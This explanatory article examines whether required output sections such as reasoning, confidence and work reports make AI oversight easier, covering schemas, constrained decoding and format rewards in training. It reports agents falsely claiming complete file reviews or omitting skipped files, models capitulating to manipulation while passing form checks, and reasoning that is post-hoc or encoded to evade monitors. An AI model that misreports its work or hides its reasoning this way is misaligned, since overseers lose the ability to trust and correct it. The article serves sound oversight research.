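# Required sections in AI output: do they make oversight easier, or do models only fill them in?

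## What is mandated output structure, and what is it meant to do for oversight?

Mandated output structure is a requirement that a language model's output contain designated sections, such as reasoning, an answer, a confidence figure, a list of sources or a report of the work done. Without instructions about form, a model usually answers in ordinary prose, which is easy for people to read but harder for software to process. A program that has to extract the answer and pass it on needs the beginning and end of the answer to be marked. So does a monitor, which is a program or model that reads another model's output to detect errors or misconduct.

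Whether the sections help an overseer depends on what the model writes in them. A model can fill in every section without giving its overseer any useful information, just as an employee can submit a complete timesheet that bears little relation to the hours they worked. Most of the evidence on how often this happens, and whether anyone can detect it, dates from 2025 and 2026.

### How developers impose a structure

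The simplest way to mandate output structure is to ask for it in the prompt. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, gives a typical example. Its prompt requires four tagged sections in a fixed order: the reasoning, the final answer, an analysis of where that reasoning might be wrong, and a confidence level between 0 and 1. The analysis must name specific uncertainties and avoid generic statements. Nothing enforces these requirements, so the developer's software has to detect when the model skips the analysis.

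A schema is a stricter option. It is a machine-readable description of the sections an output must have, called fields, and the type of value each may hold. OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature is a current example. The developer writes the schema in JSON, a common text format for labelled data, and the model's answer follows it, with every field present. OpenAI requires every field to be mandatory, but a developer can let the model leave one empty by allowing the value null. The model writes the fields in the order the schema lists them, which matters because each token depends on the text before it. *SEAR* (2026), which describes a system for evaluating and routing requests to models, puts a reasoning field first so that the model writes its reasoning before it fills in the other fields.

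Such guarantees come from the decoder, the part of the system that picks each token. In constrained decoding, it blocks every token that would break the required format. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the documentation for the equivalent feature in the Claude models, explains that the platform compiles the schema into a grammar for this purpose and adds an instruction about the format to the prompt. The guarantee covers little beyond form, and it can fail when the model refuses a request or reaches its length limit. Anthropic's interface also rejects schemas that set a minimum or maximum for a number, so a confidence of 90 on a scale from 0 to 1 gets through unless the developer's own code catches it. OpenAI warns that outputs can still contain mistakes and that a model may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema.

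Developers can also train a model to follow a required structure. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version of the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). DeepSeek gave this version a template with one pair of tags for reasoning and another for the answer, then rewarded it during training for enclosing its reasoning in the tags. The stated purpose was partly oversight. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that marking off the reasoning makes the model easier to interpret and its outputs easier to analyse afterwards.

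### Rewards and the GRPO advantage

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a rule scores each one with a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward. The accuracy reward checked the final answer, for instance against the known solution of a maths problem, and the format reward checked the tags. Neither directly scored what the model wrote between the reasoning tags. DeepSeek deliberately constrained only the structure so that it could observe how the reasoning developed without guidance.

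A raw reward means little without a comparison, because one point may be a good score on a hard question and a poor one on an easy question. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that DeepSeek used, supplies the comparison by having the model answer each question several times, sixteen in this case. Each response then gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

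Training makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction has a stronger effect. (The full method also limits how much a single update can change the model.) Suppose a correct answer and correct tags earn one point each, and all sixteen responses use the tags but only four have the right answer. Four responses score 2 and twelve score 1. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all sixteen had scored the same, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

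The tags did not affect these advantages, because every response had them. A reward changes the model only when the responses in a group score differently on it. The advantage is also a single number for the whole response, so the update strengthens the reasoning along with the answer, whether or not the reasoning helped produce the correct answer.

### What overseers hope to gain

The most modest benefit is that a monitor knows where to look. In OpenAI's interface, for example, a refusal appears in a separate field, so software can detect it without interpreting the wording. Fields are also easy to store and compare. An overseer with ten thousand confidence figures in a database can calculate how often the answers marked 0.9 were right. If the figures were in prose, a person or another model would first have to extract them, and would get a few wrong.

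Another argument is that structure makes omissions visible, because a reader can spot a missing section more easily than a caveat missing from an essay. This works well when the structure comes from a prompt. Constrained decoding weakens this benefit because it prevents the model from leaving out a required field, so a model with nothing to report still has to write something of the right type. Allowing null makes the omission visible again, provided the model uses it. *Prober.ai* (2026), which presents a tool that questions writers about their argumentative essays, takes this approach. Its schema requires a field for the passage that prompted each question, but the model may return null.

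The most ambitious claim is that a required section makes the model address a question it might otherwise skip. A model that has to fill in an analysis of its uncertainty will at least write about uncertainty. But the section's position limits its effect. The prompt from *Reaching Beyond the Mode* puts the analysis after the answer and before the confidence figure, so the analysis can inform the confidence figure but cannot improve the answer.

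*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists conditions that must hold before reading a model's reasoning is useful for safety. The written reasoning must exist, be necessary for complex tasks, be legible, and reflect the computation the model performed. A monitor reading it must also catch more harmful behaviour than it would by watching the model's actions alone. A format requirement can put text in a known place, but it does not guarantee the other conditions. Little published research measures whether required sections improve oversight compared with free text, so the general case for structure still rests more on argument than on experiment.

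### Twelve files and three checks

Suppose an agent, a language model that can call tools such as a file reader, must review twelve code files and return five fields: files read, findings, reasoning, confidence and sources. It lists all twelve files as read, describes a fault in file 4, explains the fault, gives a confidence of 0.9 and cites the relevant lines. The first field is a work report, an agent's own account of what it did and what it established.

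In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave commercial coding agents sets of files to review, a task similar to real ones, and compared each final response with the recorded tool calls.

Two of the five fields, reasoning and sources, are more complicated on current products than they look. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a field named "reasoning" or "trace" can cause several Claude models to decline the request, because a safety classifier treats it as an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning. Anthropic advises developers to ask instead for a short explanation, the evidence behind a result or a summary of actions. These models do their thinking in a separate text before they answer, and the schema does not constrain that text. The model writes the reasoning field afterward, so the field may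 not match the thinking. Anthropic also does not allow developers to combine its built-in citation feature with a JSON schema, so the model writes the sources field as ordinary text.

An overseer can examine the report in three ways. A form check tests whether a section is present and of the right type. A record check compares a section's content with evidence the model did not write, such as a log of tool calls. A causal test changes an input, a text or an internal state to see whether a section reflects what produced the answer.

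| Field | Form check | Record check | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read | The list has twelve file names | The log shows text from each named file reaching the model | The list gets shorter when the overseer withholds a file |
| Findings | The field contains text | The fault exists at the place described | The finding disappears when the overseer repairs the fault |
| Reasoning | The field contains text | Statements about the code match the code | Altering the reasoning, or planting a hint in the prompt, changes the findings in the way the text would lead a reader to expect |
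| Confidence | The value is a number in the right range | Over many reviews, findings marked 0.9 hold up about nine times in ten | The number falls when the overseer weakens the evidence |
| Sources | Each entry has a file name and line numbers | The cited lines exist and support the finding | Removing the cited lines removes the finding |

Form checks take almost no effort, but *Evaluation Theater*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, shows that they can miss every case of a model giving in to manipulation. In a simulated security operation with eight models, a software gate measured how completely each output addressed the evidence. Models changed their verdict legitimately in 144 trials and gave in to manipulation in 49. All 193 outputs got a perfect score, and the gate blocked none of them. The sections still contained useful information. Some models wrote down their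 suspicion of the manipulator before reversing the verdict anyway, and a measure based on content rather than completeness separated the legitimate changes from the capitulations well (0.934 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Reading the text more closely does not always help either. *GroundEval* (2026) asked an agent whether anyone had created a certain page in a company's document system on a certain date. The agent answered that nobody had. Two model judges that saw only the prose scored the response 0.90 and 0.85. But the agent had barely searched, and comparing its search log with the places it should have looked gave a score of 0.273.

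Some record checks are very simple. The server behind *Prober.ai*, for example, discards any quotation that does not appear word for word in the student's essay. Passing a record check proves only what the record can show, so *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) urges auditors to ask which property each piece of evidence supports, by what mechanism and under what assumptions about trust. In their file reviews, Smyth and colleagues count a file as touched if a single line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results. This standard is deliberately generous, and an agent can meet it with a keyword search without ever seeing the line that contains the fault.

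Causal tests examine why the model gave its answer, which no log records. Davies and Bearman describe several. In one, the prompt includes a cue, such as a mention that a senior engineer distrusts file 4. If the agent reports a fault there only when the cue is present, and its reasoning never mentions the engineer, then the reasoning has left out a cause. Other tests edit the reasoning to see whether performance suffers, or reword it while keeping the meaning to check whether the exact wording carries hidden information. No single test catches every kind of unfaithful reasoning. All of them need repeated runs under altered conditions, so they reveal a model's tendencies on a kind of task but cannot certify a particular report.

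### Performative compliance and its four forms

Performative compliance means filling a section so that it meets the required form but its content does not serve the section's stated purpose. The term implies nothing about intent. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes a case close to the twelve-file review, in which a model promises to read each file manually and then processes them all with a batch tool. The overseer is misinformed whether or not the model "meant" the promise.

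A required section can be present but contain no information. DeepSeek observed that its R1 models sometimes produced a pair of reasoning tags with only blank lines between them, and recommended forcing every response to begin with the opening tag. A form check that tests only for the tags passes the empty pair. It also passes a reasoning field containing only "I reviewed the files carefully and considered all relevant risks", which is no more informative.

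A section can be false. The agent lists twelve files, and the log shows that it opened nine.

A section can also omit what matters. The agent truthfully describes the fault in file 4 but does not mention that it skipped three files. Every sentence matches the record, yet the reader still believes the review was complete. Figures from Smyth and colleagues show that an overseer who looks only for false statements will badly misjudge some models. Claude Opus 5 left files untouched in 61 of 100 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of them. Grok-4.6 left files untouched in 82 runs and made the false claim in only 8, but in another 54 it did not mention the gap. Opus 5 had no such runs. With omissions counted, Grok-4.6 misled the reader in 76% of its incomplete reviews and Opus 5 in 59%.

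The hardest failure to detect is a section that is true but does not reflect what produced the answer. For example, the reasoning field gives a sound argument that file 4 has a fault, but the agent flagged the file because of the remark about the senior engineer. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes three patterns that fit this failure. In post-hoc reasoning, the model arrives at the answer early and constructs the argument backwards from it. In internalised reasoning, the model needs the computation it performs while writing, but the words do not express that computation. In encoded reasoning, the words carry information through a convention, such as a codebook, that an ordinary reader would miss. Checking the section against the record does not expose the failure, because what the section states is true. The harm comes later, when the overseer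 relies on the stated argument to predict what the agent will do with the next set of files.

An honest mistake is different from all of these. If the agent reads all twelve files, reports that it did, and overlooks a fault in file 9, its findings are incomplete, but the field has still served its purpose of reporting what the agent found. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 is not misreporting on its own either, since one in ten answers at that level should be wrong. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming as asserting an action or a degree of completion that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts, whether or not the task succeeded. An agent that believes a misleading comment in the code has made a mistake about the code. If its reasoning field shows that it relied on the comment, the overseer can find and correct the error.

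## Does requiring a format change how well a model reasons?

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that language models reason less accurately when they must answer in a structured format than when they write freely. According to *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), Will Kurt then ran experiments on the same datasets and found that structure improved the results. Kurt attributed the contradiction to the original prompts, which had not asked for free and structured answers in comparable ways.

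The dispute matters for oversight because if a format lowers accuracy, the monitor sees output that is better organized but more often wrong. It also matters whether any loss comes from requesting the format in the prompt or enforcing it in the decoder, because a developer can drop the enforcement and keep the request.

### How constrained decoding works

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding applies a mask before the decoder picks one. Software tracks how far the output has got in the grammar, works out which tokens could legally come next, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and scales up what remains so that it adds up to 1 again:

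new probability of a token = old probability ÷ Z if the grammar allows the token, and 0 if it does not

Z is the total probability that the model had given to the allowed tokens. If Z is 1, the mask has changed nothing.

Suppose a model is filling in the length of a ninety-minute meeting, and the field takes a whole number of minutes. The model gives a probability of 0.5 to "1" (the start of "1.5 hours"), 0.3 to "90", and 0.2 to "an" (the start of "an hour and a half"). A person would read all three answers as ninety minutes. The mask removes "an", which makes Z 0.8, so "1" rises to 0.625 and "90" to 0.375. If the decoder picks "1", the most likely next token is a decimal point, which the grammar forbids, so the field ends up holding 1, 15, or some other number that starts with 1.

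The mask checks only the next token. Some researchers have tried to correct this by sampling from complete outputs that satisfy the grammar, in proportion to their original probability. Doing this exactly takes too much computation, so existing methods approximate it. These methods are based on the assumption that the mask is the main cause of the lost accuracy. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested that assumption in *The Format Tax*.

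### The cost of asking

Lee and colleagues gave ten models the same questions under several conditions: with no format, with a format requested in the prompt, and with the format both requested and enforced. Six models were open-weight (anyone can download and run them) and had 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the other four were commercial. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, and the questions came from benchmarks of competition mathematics, graduate science and logic puzzles. For the main comparison, the researchers switched off the models' separate thinking text.

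The open models were tested in 144 combinations of model, benchmark, format and enforcement. Accuracy was significantly worse than in free text in 72 of them and significantly better in 4. Most of the loss came from the prompt. The full request, with the grammar and examples in the prompt, lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing the format during decoding lowered it by another 1.6. When Lee and colleagues compared the two directly, they found a significant effect in 39 combinations, and in 36 of those the effect was already present with the prompt alone.

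Enforcing the format raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell slightly, from 57.3% to 55.7%. Accuracy with free text was 61.5%. A monitor that checked only the format would have recorded a large improvement.

The drop in accuracy from requesting a format seems to be partly due to length. About 71% of the structured answers were shorter than the free answers to the same question, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Answers were most likely to flip from right to wrong where the format had changed the length most, in either direction, and at the extremes more than 40% flipped. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with models cutting their reasoning short to fit the template. If so, a monitor would see less reasoning in the required section than the model would have done without the template.

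Asking for LaTeX also lowered the scores that a judge model gave to open-ended writing, by roughly 5 to 16 points. Removing the markup before judging made little difference to the drop. This is relevant to fields such as "findings", which hold prose and have no single right answer.

The newer commercial models Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano did slightly better on average when the prompt asked for a format, while the older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points. But when the decoder enforced XML, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points, because it filled the answer tags with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." This is a clear case of performative compliance, since the output had the required answer section but no answer in it. Enforcing JSON caused no such drop, so Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the model for JSON and that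 the training did not carry over to other grammars.

Yuan and colleagues also found little effect in a commercial model. They tested GPT-4o on eight datasets with three formats, also varying the instructions, and found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 cases. This count slightly overstates the result because it includes each comparison twice, at a strict and a looser threshold of significance. The five exceptions come from three pairs of dataset and format, and in one of those pairs accuracy was higher with the format. Small open models were more sensitive, with an effect in 7 of 24 cases, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was consistently robust to format. A non-significant difference does not rule out an effect, but one as large as those in the small models would have been hard to miss.

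### Are strong models immune, or only untested?

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that strong models seem unaffected by format requirements because the tests are too easy for them. On this view, following a format uses some of a model's capacity, so its reasoning suffers only when the task already pushes it near its limit.

Fan's main test used 100 hard competition problems and a long JSON schema with fields for understanding the problem, the known values, the approach, verified steps and the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% in free text and 88.7% in JSON, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% in free text to 52.5% in JSON. On grade-school problems, no format made a significant difference for any of the four models.

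Much of Haiku's collapse came from a token limit rather than a shortage of capacity. About half of its JSON answers were cut off at 2,048 tokens, and with a limit of 8,192 it scored 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini is better evidence for the capacity theory, because it never hit the limit and still dropped from 62.3% to 34.3%. When Fan used a prose prompt that asked for the same content as the schema without imposing a format, GPT-4o-mini scored 53.7%. So about 9 of the 28 lost points came with the longer instructions, and about 19 with the format itself.

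It is unclear whether this extends to stronger models. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, but the drop could easily be chance. It became statistically significant only when Fan pooled it with a second benchmark after seeing the results. More troubling, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% in a later rerun with the long schema, down from 93% in the original run. Fan attributes this to changes in how Anthropic served the model, since the other conditions stayed stable, but nobody outside the company can confirm that. An overseer who tested a schema on a hosted model last month therefore cannot assume that the result still holds.

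### When masking cannot hurt

All of this concerns the format as a whole. For the mask alone there is now a proof. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, consider a model that has received a prompt and finished its reasoning, and ask how likely it is to write the right answer with and without the mask. The mask rescales the probability at every token, so the effects multiply:

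probability of the right answer with the mask = probability without it ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each path factor Z is the share of probability the model gave to allowed tokens at one step along the right answer, which is T tokens long. No path factor can be larger than 1, so dividing by their product never makes the right answer less likely. Suppose the model has a 0.6 chance of writing the right answer in the right form, and the path factors multiply to 0.9, perhaps because there was a 0.1 chance that it would open with a forbidden "Sure". With the mask, the chance of the right answer becomes 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.67.

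The proof assumes that the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning are the same in both conditions, that the constraint allows the right answer, and that at every step at least one allowed token has a probability above zero. It also counts a correct answer in the wrong form as wrong.

The result depends mostly on that last assumption. In the example, a lenient reader would also accept "Sure, the answer is 12". If the answers that begin with "Sure" are right as often as the others, the lenient score is already 0.67 without the mask, and the mask doesn't improve it. If the "Sure" answers are always right, the score without the mask is 0.7, and the mask lowers it by three points. The ninety-minute meeting is an extreme case, in which the mask raises the chance of a right answer from 0.3 to 0.375 under strict scoring but lowers it from 1 to 0.375 under lenient scoring.

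The experiments that accompany the proof show the same thing. Nguyen and colleagues asked open models for JSON on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Llama3-8B scored 42.1% without a mask and 71.8% with one. But software could parse only 58.7% of the unmasked outputs, and the scorer counted the rest as wrong. Among the outputs that parsed, accuracy was 71.7%, so the model was no worse at arithmetic without the mask. Qwen3-8B went from 56.7% to 90.9% for the same reason, with 62.6% of its unmasked outputs parsing. The outputs that failed to parse included valid JSON inside a Markdown code fence, a wrapper that many programs accept.

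Constraining the answer more tightly can also raise accuracy. On a task that asked for the last letters of four names, Nguyen and colleagues restricted the answer field to exactly four letters, which raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points over the format alone. In one case the reasoning listed o, y, a and a, but the unconstrained answer was "oya". With the constraint, it became "oyaa". The user gets a better answer, but the constraint also removes a mismatch between reasoning and answer that a monitor could have used as a sign of carelessness.

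The proof does not establish whether constraints on the reasoning itself help or hurt, because they may exclude good lines of reasoning along with bad ones. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on the 2026 AIME by 6.6 points. The format can also reduce accuracy even when the mask is harmless. With masks in both cases, Llama3-8B scored 2.0% on the four-names task when it had to reason inside a JSON field and 71.0% when it reasoned in free text and then gave a JSON answer. Nguyen and colleagues therefore agree with Lee and colleagues that the loss in accuracy comes mainly from the format the prompt asks for.

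### Why the measurements disagree

Verma (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request", a chapter of *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book of measurements on running open models. Verma tested three models on 200 GSM8K problems, five times each, with thinking switched off.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Cost of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
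| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 4.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 25.3 points |

Asking for JSON helped two of the three models and slightly hurt the third. Enforcing JSON hurt all three, and it hurt Llama-3.1-8B badly. The gpt-oss-20b result with enforced JSON is noisy.

The proof applies to complete outputs as well as final answers, so enforcement makes every output that the grammar allows at least as likely as it was before. With the same prompt and settings, then, enforcement can lower a score only by ruling out outputs that the scorer would have accepted. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B may have been writing its working before the JSON object, with a tolerant scorer picking out the number at the end. A grammar that requires an opening brace as the first token would prevent that, and if the schema also lacked a reasoning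 field, the model would have had nowhere to work. This is a guess, because the chapter doesn't include the schema or the scoring rule. By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues found that on the same benchmark, with a slightly older Llama of the same size, enforcement raised the score by about 30 points under strict scoring.

The scoring method alone can substantially change how much a format appears to hurt reasoning. Lee and colleagues first marked the mathematics answers with a fixed extraction rule, which repeatedly missed correct answers inside unfamiliar markup, and measured an average loss of 10.1 points. When a model judged the answers instead, the loss shrank to 6.6 points, so about a third of the apparent loss came from marking errors. In their remaining comparisons they also accepted correct answers in broken formats, which makes a small loss from enforcing the format unsurprising.

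The difficulty of the questions also matters. GSM8K is easy for most of these models, and Fan found that format had little effect on it, whereas Lee and colleagues found their clearest losses on harder mathematics. A model also needs enough tokens to finish its answer. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in free text because thinking was on by mistake and the answers hit the token limit. Verma noticed the mistake only because the score was implausibly low.

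So the studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Asking for a format can shorten or redirect the reasoning. Enforcing it with a mask adds little effect on average, but a grammar that blocks a particular model's normal way of working can do serious harm. Verma advises testing the exact model with the exact schema, and considering requesting the format without enforcing it if the model proves fragile. That option also helps an overseer, because a malformed output is at least a visible failure.

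### A valid tool call can still be wrong

When a model calls a tool, it writes the tool's name and a set of arguments in a fixed format, and other software acts on them. Structure is hardest to avoid here, and the output can leave out reasoning entirely. Fan made GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, submit its answers to the hard mathematics problems through a function call. It got 10% right, against 60% in free text. The forced calls contained only arguments, with no working before them. When asked for any valid JSON, without a particular schema, the model got 51% right. When Fan made the function call optional, the model used it in only 8 of 100 answers and got 57% right.

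The larger GPT-4o failed in a similar way when its JSON had only an answer field. Its accuracy dropped from 56.3% to 17.0%, and adding a reasoning field raised it to 58.7%. In such cases the answers are worse, and a monitor has no text that might explain why. The problem is the lack of space to reason, more than function calling itself. Yuan and colleagues found that function calling gave GPT-4o better results than requesting the format in the prompt on five of eight datasets, and their formats paired each answer with reasoning.

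Even when nothing suppresses the model's reasoning, a schema can check only what it describes. For example, it can require a meeting's duration to be a positive whole number, but it can't check whether that number matches the thirty minutes the user requested.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), a benchmark of small models, measures validity and correctness separately. In its calendar test, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 requests for meetings into tool calls. Every call was valid both with a prompt alone and with the schema enforced, but 91.5% were correct with the prompt alone and 48.0% with the schema enforced. Of the 104 wrong calls with the schema enforced, 102 had only the duration wrong. For example, one request for a thirty-minute meeting produced a call that a calendar would accept, with the right date, time, attendee and topic but a duration of 180 minutes.

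The proof makes this loss puzzling. All the calls were valid without enforcement, so for the mask to lower the score, either the prompts must have differed or the decoder must have blocked something the validator accepted. For example, a decoder's grammar may fix the order of the fields and the spaces between them, both of which a JSON validator ignores. Ray does not isolate the cause. One small model repeatedly got one field wrong, which looks more like a quirk of that combination than a general loss of reasoning, but a developer who tracked only the validity rate would have missed it.

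Ray's wider test, which used three models of under 2 billion parameters on simple puzzles, had less dramatic results. Enforcing an answer-only schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% and lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. But the share of outputs that were both correct and valid hardly changed, going from 12.0% to 11.0%, because many of the correct answers produced with the prompt alone were in malformed objects. The larger change was in valid outputs with wrong content, which rose from 49.5% to 88.9% of the total. Without enforcement, many bad outputs caused parse errors, so a monitor that relied on those errors as a warning would get none once the schema was enforced.

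Verma found the same separation between validity and correctness on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark of tool use. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema left their correctness unchanged at about 55%. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised validity by 15.5 points and correctness by 5.5. The models differed more in how often they avoided calls they shouldn't make, which can't be judged by checking a call's format. On requests that no available tool could serve, Qwen3-8B refrained from calling one 91.5% of the time and Mistral-7B only 46%.

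In the same test, another model wrote its tool calls in a format that the benchmark's parser could not read. The parser counted these as no call, so the model got an excellent score for restraint, 97.5%. An overseer who logs "no tool call" should check that the entry does not also cover calls that the software failed to recognise.

### Field names and field order

A model generates each field name as text just before the value, so the name works as part of the prompt. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, changed the name of the reasoning field from "steps" to "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". Everything else stayed the same, including the schema described in the prompt. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose by 7.8 points and Llama-3.2-3B's fell by 12.1. Five of the seven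 models gained and two lost. On a harder set of problems, most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

For some models, the harm may come from a mismatch between the field name in the prompt and the one the decoder enforces. When Le put the long name in both places, Llama-3.2-3B went from 60.5% to 68.5%, well above where it started. But Qwen2.5-7B did best with the mismatch, so no general rule follows. Renaming a field changes the instructions, so if an overseer renames "steps" to "justification" halfway through a year of monitoring, the figures from before and after the change may not be comparable.

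A model writes the fields in order, so a reasoning field that follows the answer can only explain or defend the answer, not improve it. The experiments support putting the reasoning first, but only indirectly, because Lee, Nguyen, Le and their colleagues all kept the order of the fields fixed. Lee and colleagues noticed that one open model, Nemotron-3-nano, often began its free-form answers to logic puzzles by filling in a table before it had worked through the clues, and its early mistakes spread. It did better with a JSON format that put a reasoning field before the answer, which made it go through the clues in sequence. The size of the effect of order alone is unknown, but putting the reasoning first takes no extra work.

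### Reasoning freely first and formatting second

Other models besides Nemotron also benefited from a required reasoning field. In free text, OLMo-3.1-32B gave a quick guess with no reasoning on 16% of the logic puzzles, and the structured format eliminated these guesses. With XML, one version of the prompt led Nemotron to write more than 2,000 tokens, compared with a median of 160 in its free-text answers. GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast also improved on the puzzles, and a manual check found that most of their free-text failures were real reasoning errors. Fan found that the direction of the effect depended on the subject. The long schema raised Haiku's score on law by 15 points, perhaps because it led the model to examine each option, but lowered its score by 13 points on physics, where each step has to follow from the last.

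These gains depended on the model and the task, and Lee and colleagues regard them as exceptions. But the gains support the claim that a required section can make a model do work it would otherwise skip, at least when it tends to guess. They do not show that the work in the section produced the answer. Showing that takes a different kind of test.

In most other cases, the remedy is to separate answering from formatting. The model answers freely, and a second call puts the answer into the required format. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved accuracy over the one-step format in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Letting the model think in a separate text before its formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and worsened it in 11. Thinking first did not restore the quality of the writing, but the second call partly restored it. In Fan's experiments, a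 single prompt telling the model to reason first and format afterwards brought Haiku's accuracy back up from 54.3% to 82.0%. It raised GPT-4o-mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%, close to its 59.6% in free text. Ray saw the same pattern in a smaller study of four small models. They gave 26.8% right answers with an answer-only schema, 36.5% with a schema that included a short rationale, and 40.7% when they formatted the answer after reasoning.

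The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens and adds a delay. It also means that the monitor reads a rewrite of the original reasoning, which a different model may have produced, as in the two-step method that Nguyen and colleagues tested. These experiments scored the final answers or the quality of the writing, and did not check whether the rewrite kept the doubts and wrong turns in the original. An overseer who uses this method should keep both texts.

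## Why does reinforcement learning teach the format before the substance?

A format reward, given during training for correct form regardless of content, changes the model itself, whereas a prompt or a mask shapes one answer at a time. In several training runs that researchers have examined closely, the form improved within the first few dozen steps, while the content improved more slowly or stalled. This happens in large part because GRPO computes its updates by scoring each response against the others to the same question.

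### When every answer in the group is wrong

Suppose a model answers a hard maths problem eight times. None of the answers is correct, but four of them are in the required tags. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer, all eight responses score 0, and with no difference between them the model learns nothing from the problem. If the reward is 1 for correct tags, four responses score 1 and four score 0. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation:

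advantage of a well-formed response = (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1

advantage of a malformed response = (0 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = −1

The update makes the tags more probable, even though every answer inside them was wrong. Adding the format and correctness rewards together gives the same result, because the correctness reward adds zero to every total.

After enough of these updates, all eight responses have the tags. The format reward then also stops changing the model, and only differences in correctness still do.

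Models learn the format first because, early in training, the responses in a group differ in format more often than in correctness. Suppose a model is right 2% of the time and uses the tags half the time (invented figures). Only about 15% of groups of eight responses will contain both right and wrong answers, but more than 99% will contain responses both with and without the tags. So at the start the model can learn the format from nearly every problem, but the substance from only a few. Once it uses the tags 98% of the time, it can learn the format from only about 15% of groups.

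*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training runs that went wrong, shows how often a correctness reward can give a model nothing to learn from on hard problems. In one run, a 32-billion-parameter model made eight attempts at each competition problem. For about 70% of the steps, every attempt was wrong and the model didn't change at all. The run looked so dead in the log that Verma's team drafted the order to stop it, but they kept it going after noticing that the remaining steps had a healthy average reward of 0.48.

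A correctness reward also teaches format, because the grader can't mark an answer correct unless it finds it. Suppose four of eight responses reach the right answer, but only two put it in the box that a strict grader checks. Those two get an advantage of about +1.73. The other six get about −0.58, including the two that gave the right answer in plain prose. Training therefore pushes the model to use the box even if the developer never set up a format reward.

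Format may also be quick to learn because it is a small change. The same tags work for every problem, so each update reinforces the last, whereas a better approach to a geometry problem may not help with an algebra problem. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. They followed the same features through 600 steps of training on maths. Substantial change was concentrated in roughly ten features. The ones that grew stronger responded mostly to things like paragraph breaks, arithmetic operators and the markers around formulas. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps, and features tied to reasoning changed later.

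### The first fifteen steps

The clearest test of format learning is to reward only format. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train maths models with one of two rewards. The first gave 1 for a correct answer. The second gave 1 for any valid mathematical expression in a box, right or wrong, and nothing for an empty box or an invalid expression such as "x +* 2". The researchers then tested the models on MATH500 (500 competition problems) and two mathematics competitions, the 2024 AIME and the 2023 AMC.

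For about the first 15 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the main model, reached almost the same accuracy whether it was rewarded only for format or for correctness. Those steps produced about 85% of the total improvement and used fewer than 2,000 problems, with 128 problems per step and eight responses to each. After that, the model trained only on format had barely improved by step 100, while the one trained on correctness kept improving.

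The table below shows the final averages over the three tests after training on a set of 17,000 problems. The last column divides the gain from the format reward by the gain from the correctness reward.

| Model | Untrained | Format reward only | Correctness reward | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 41.0% | 43.1% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 51.6% | 53.0% | 91% |
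| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 62.6% | 64.5% | 77% |
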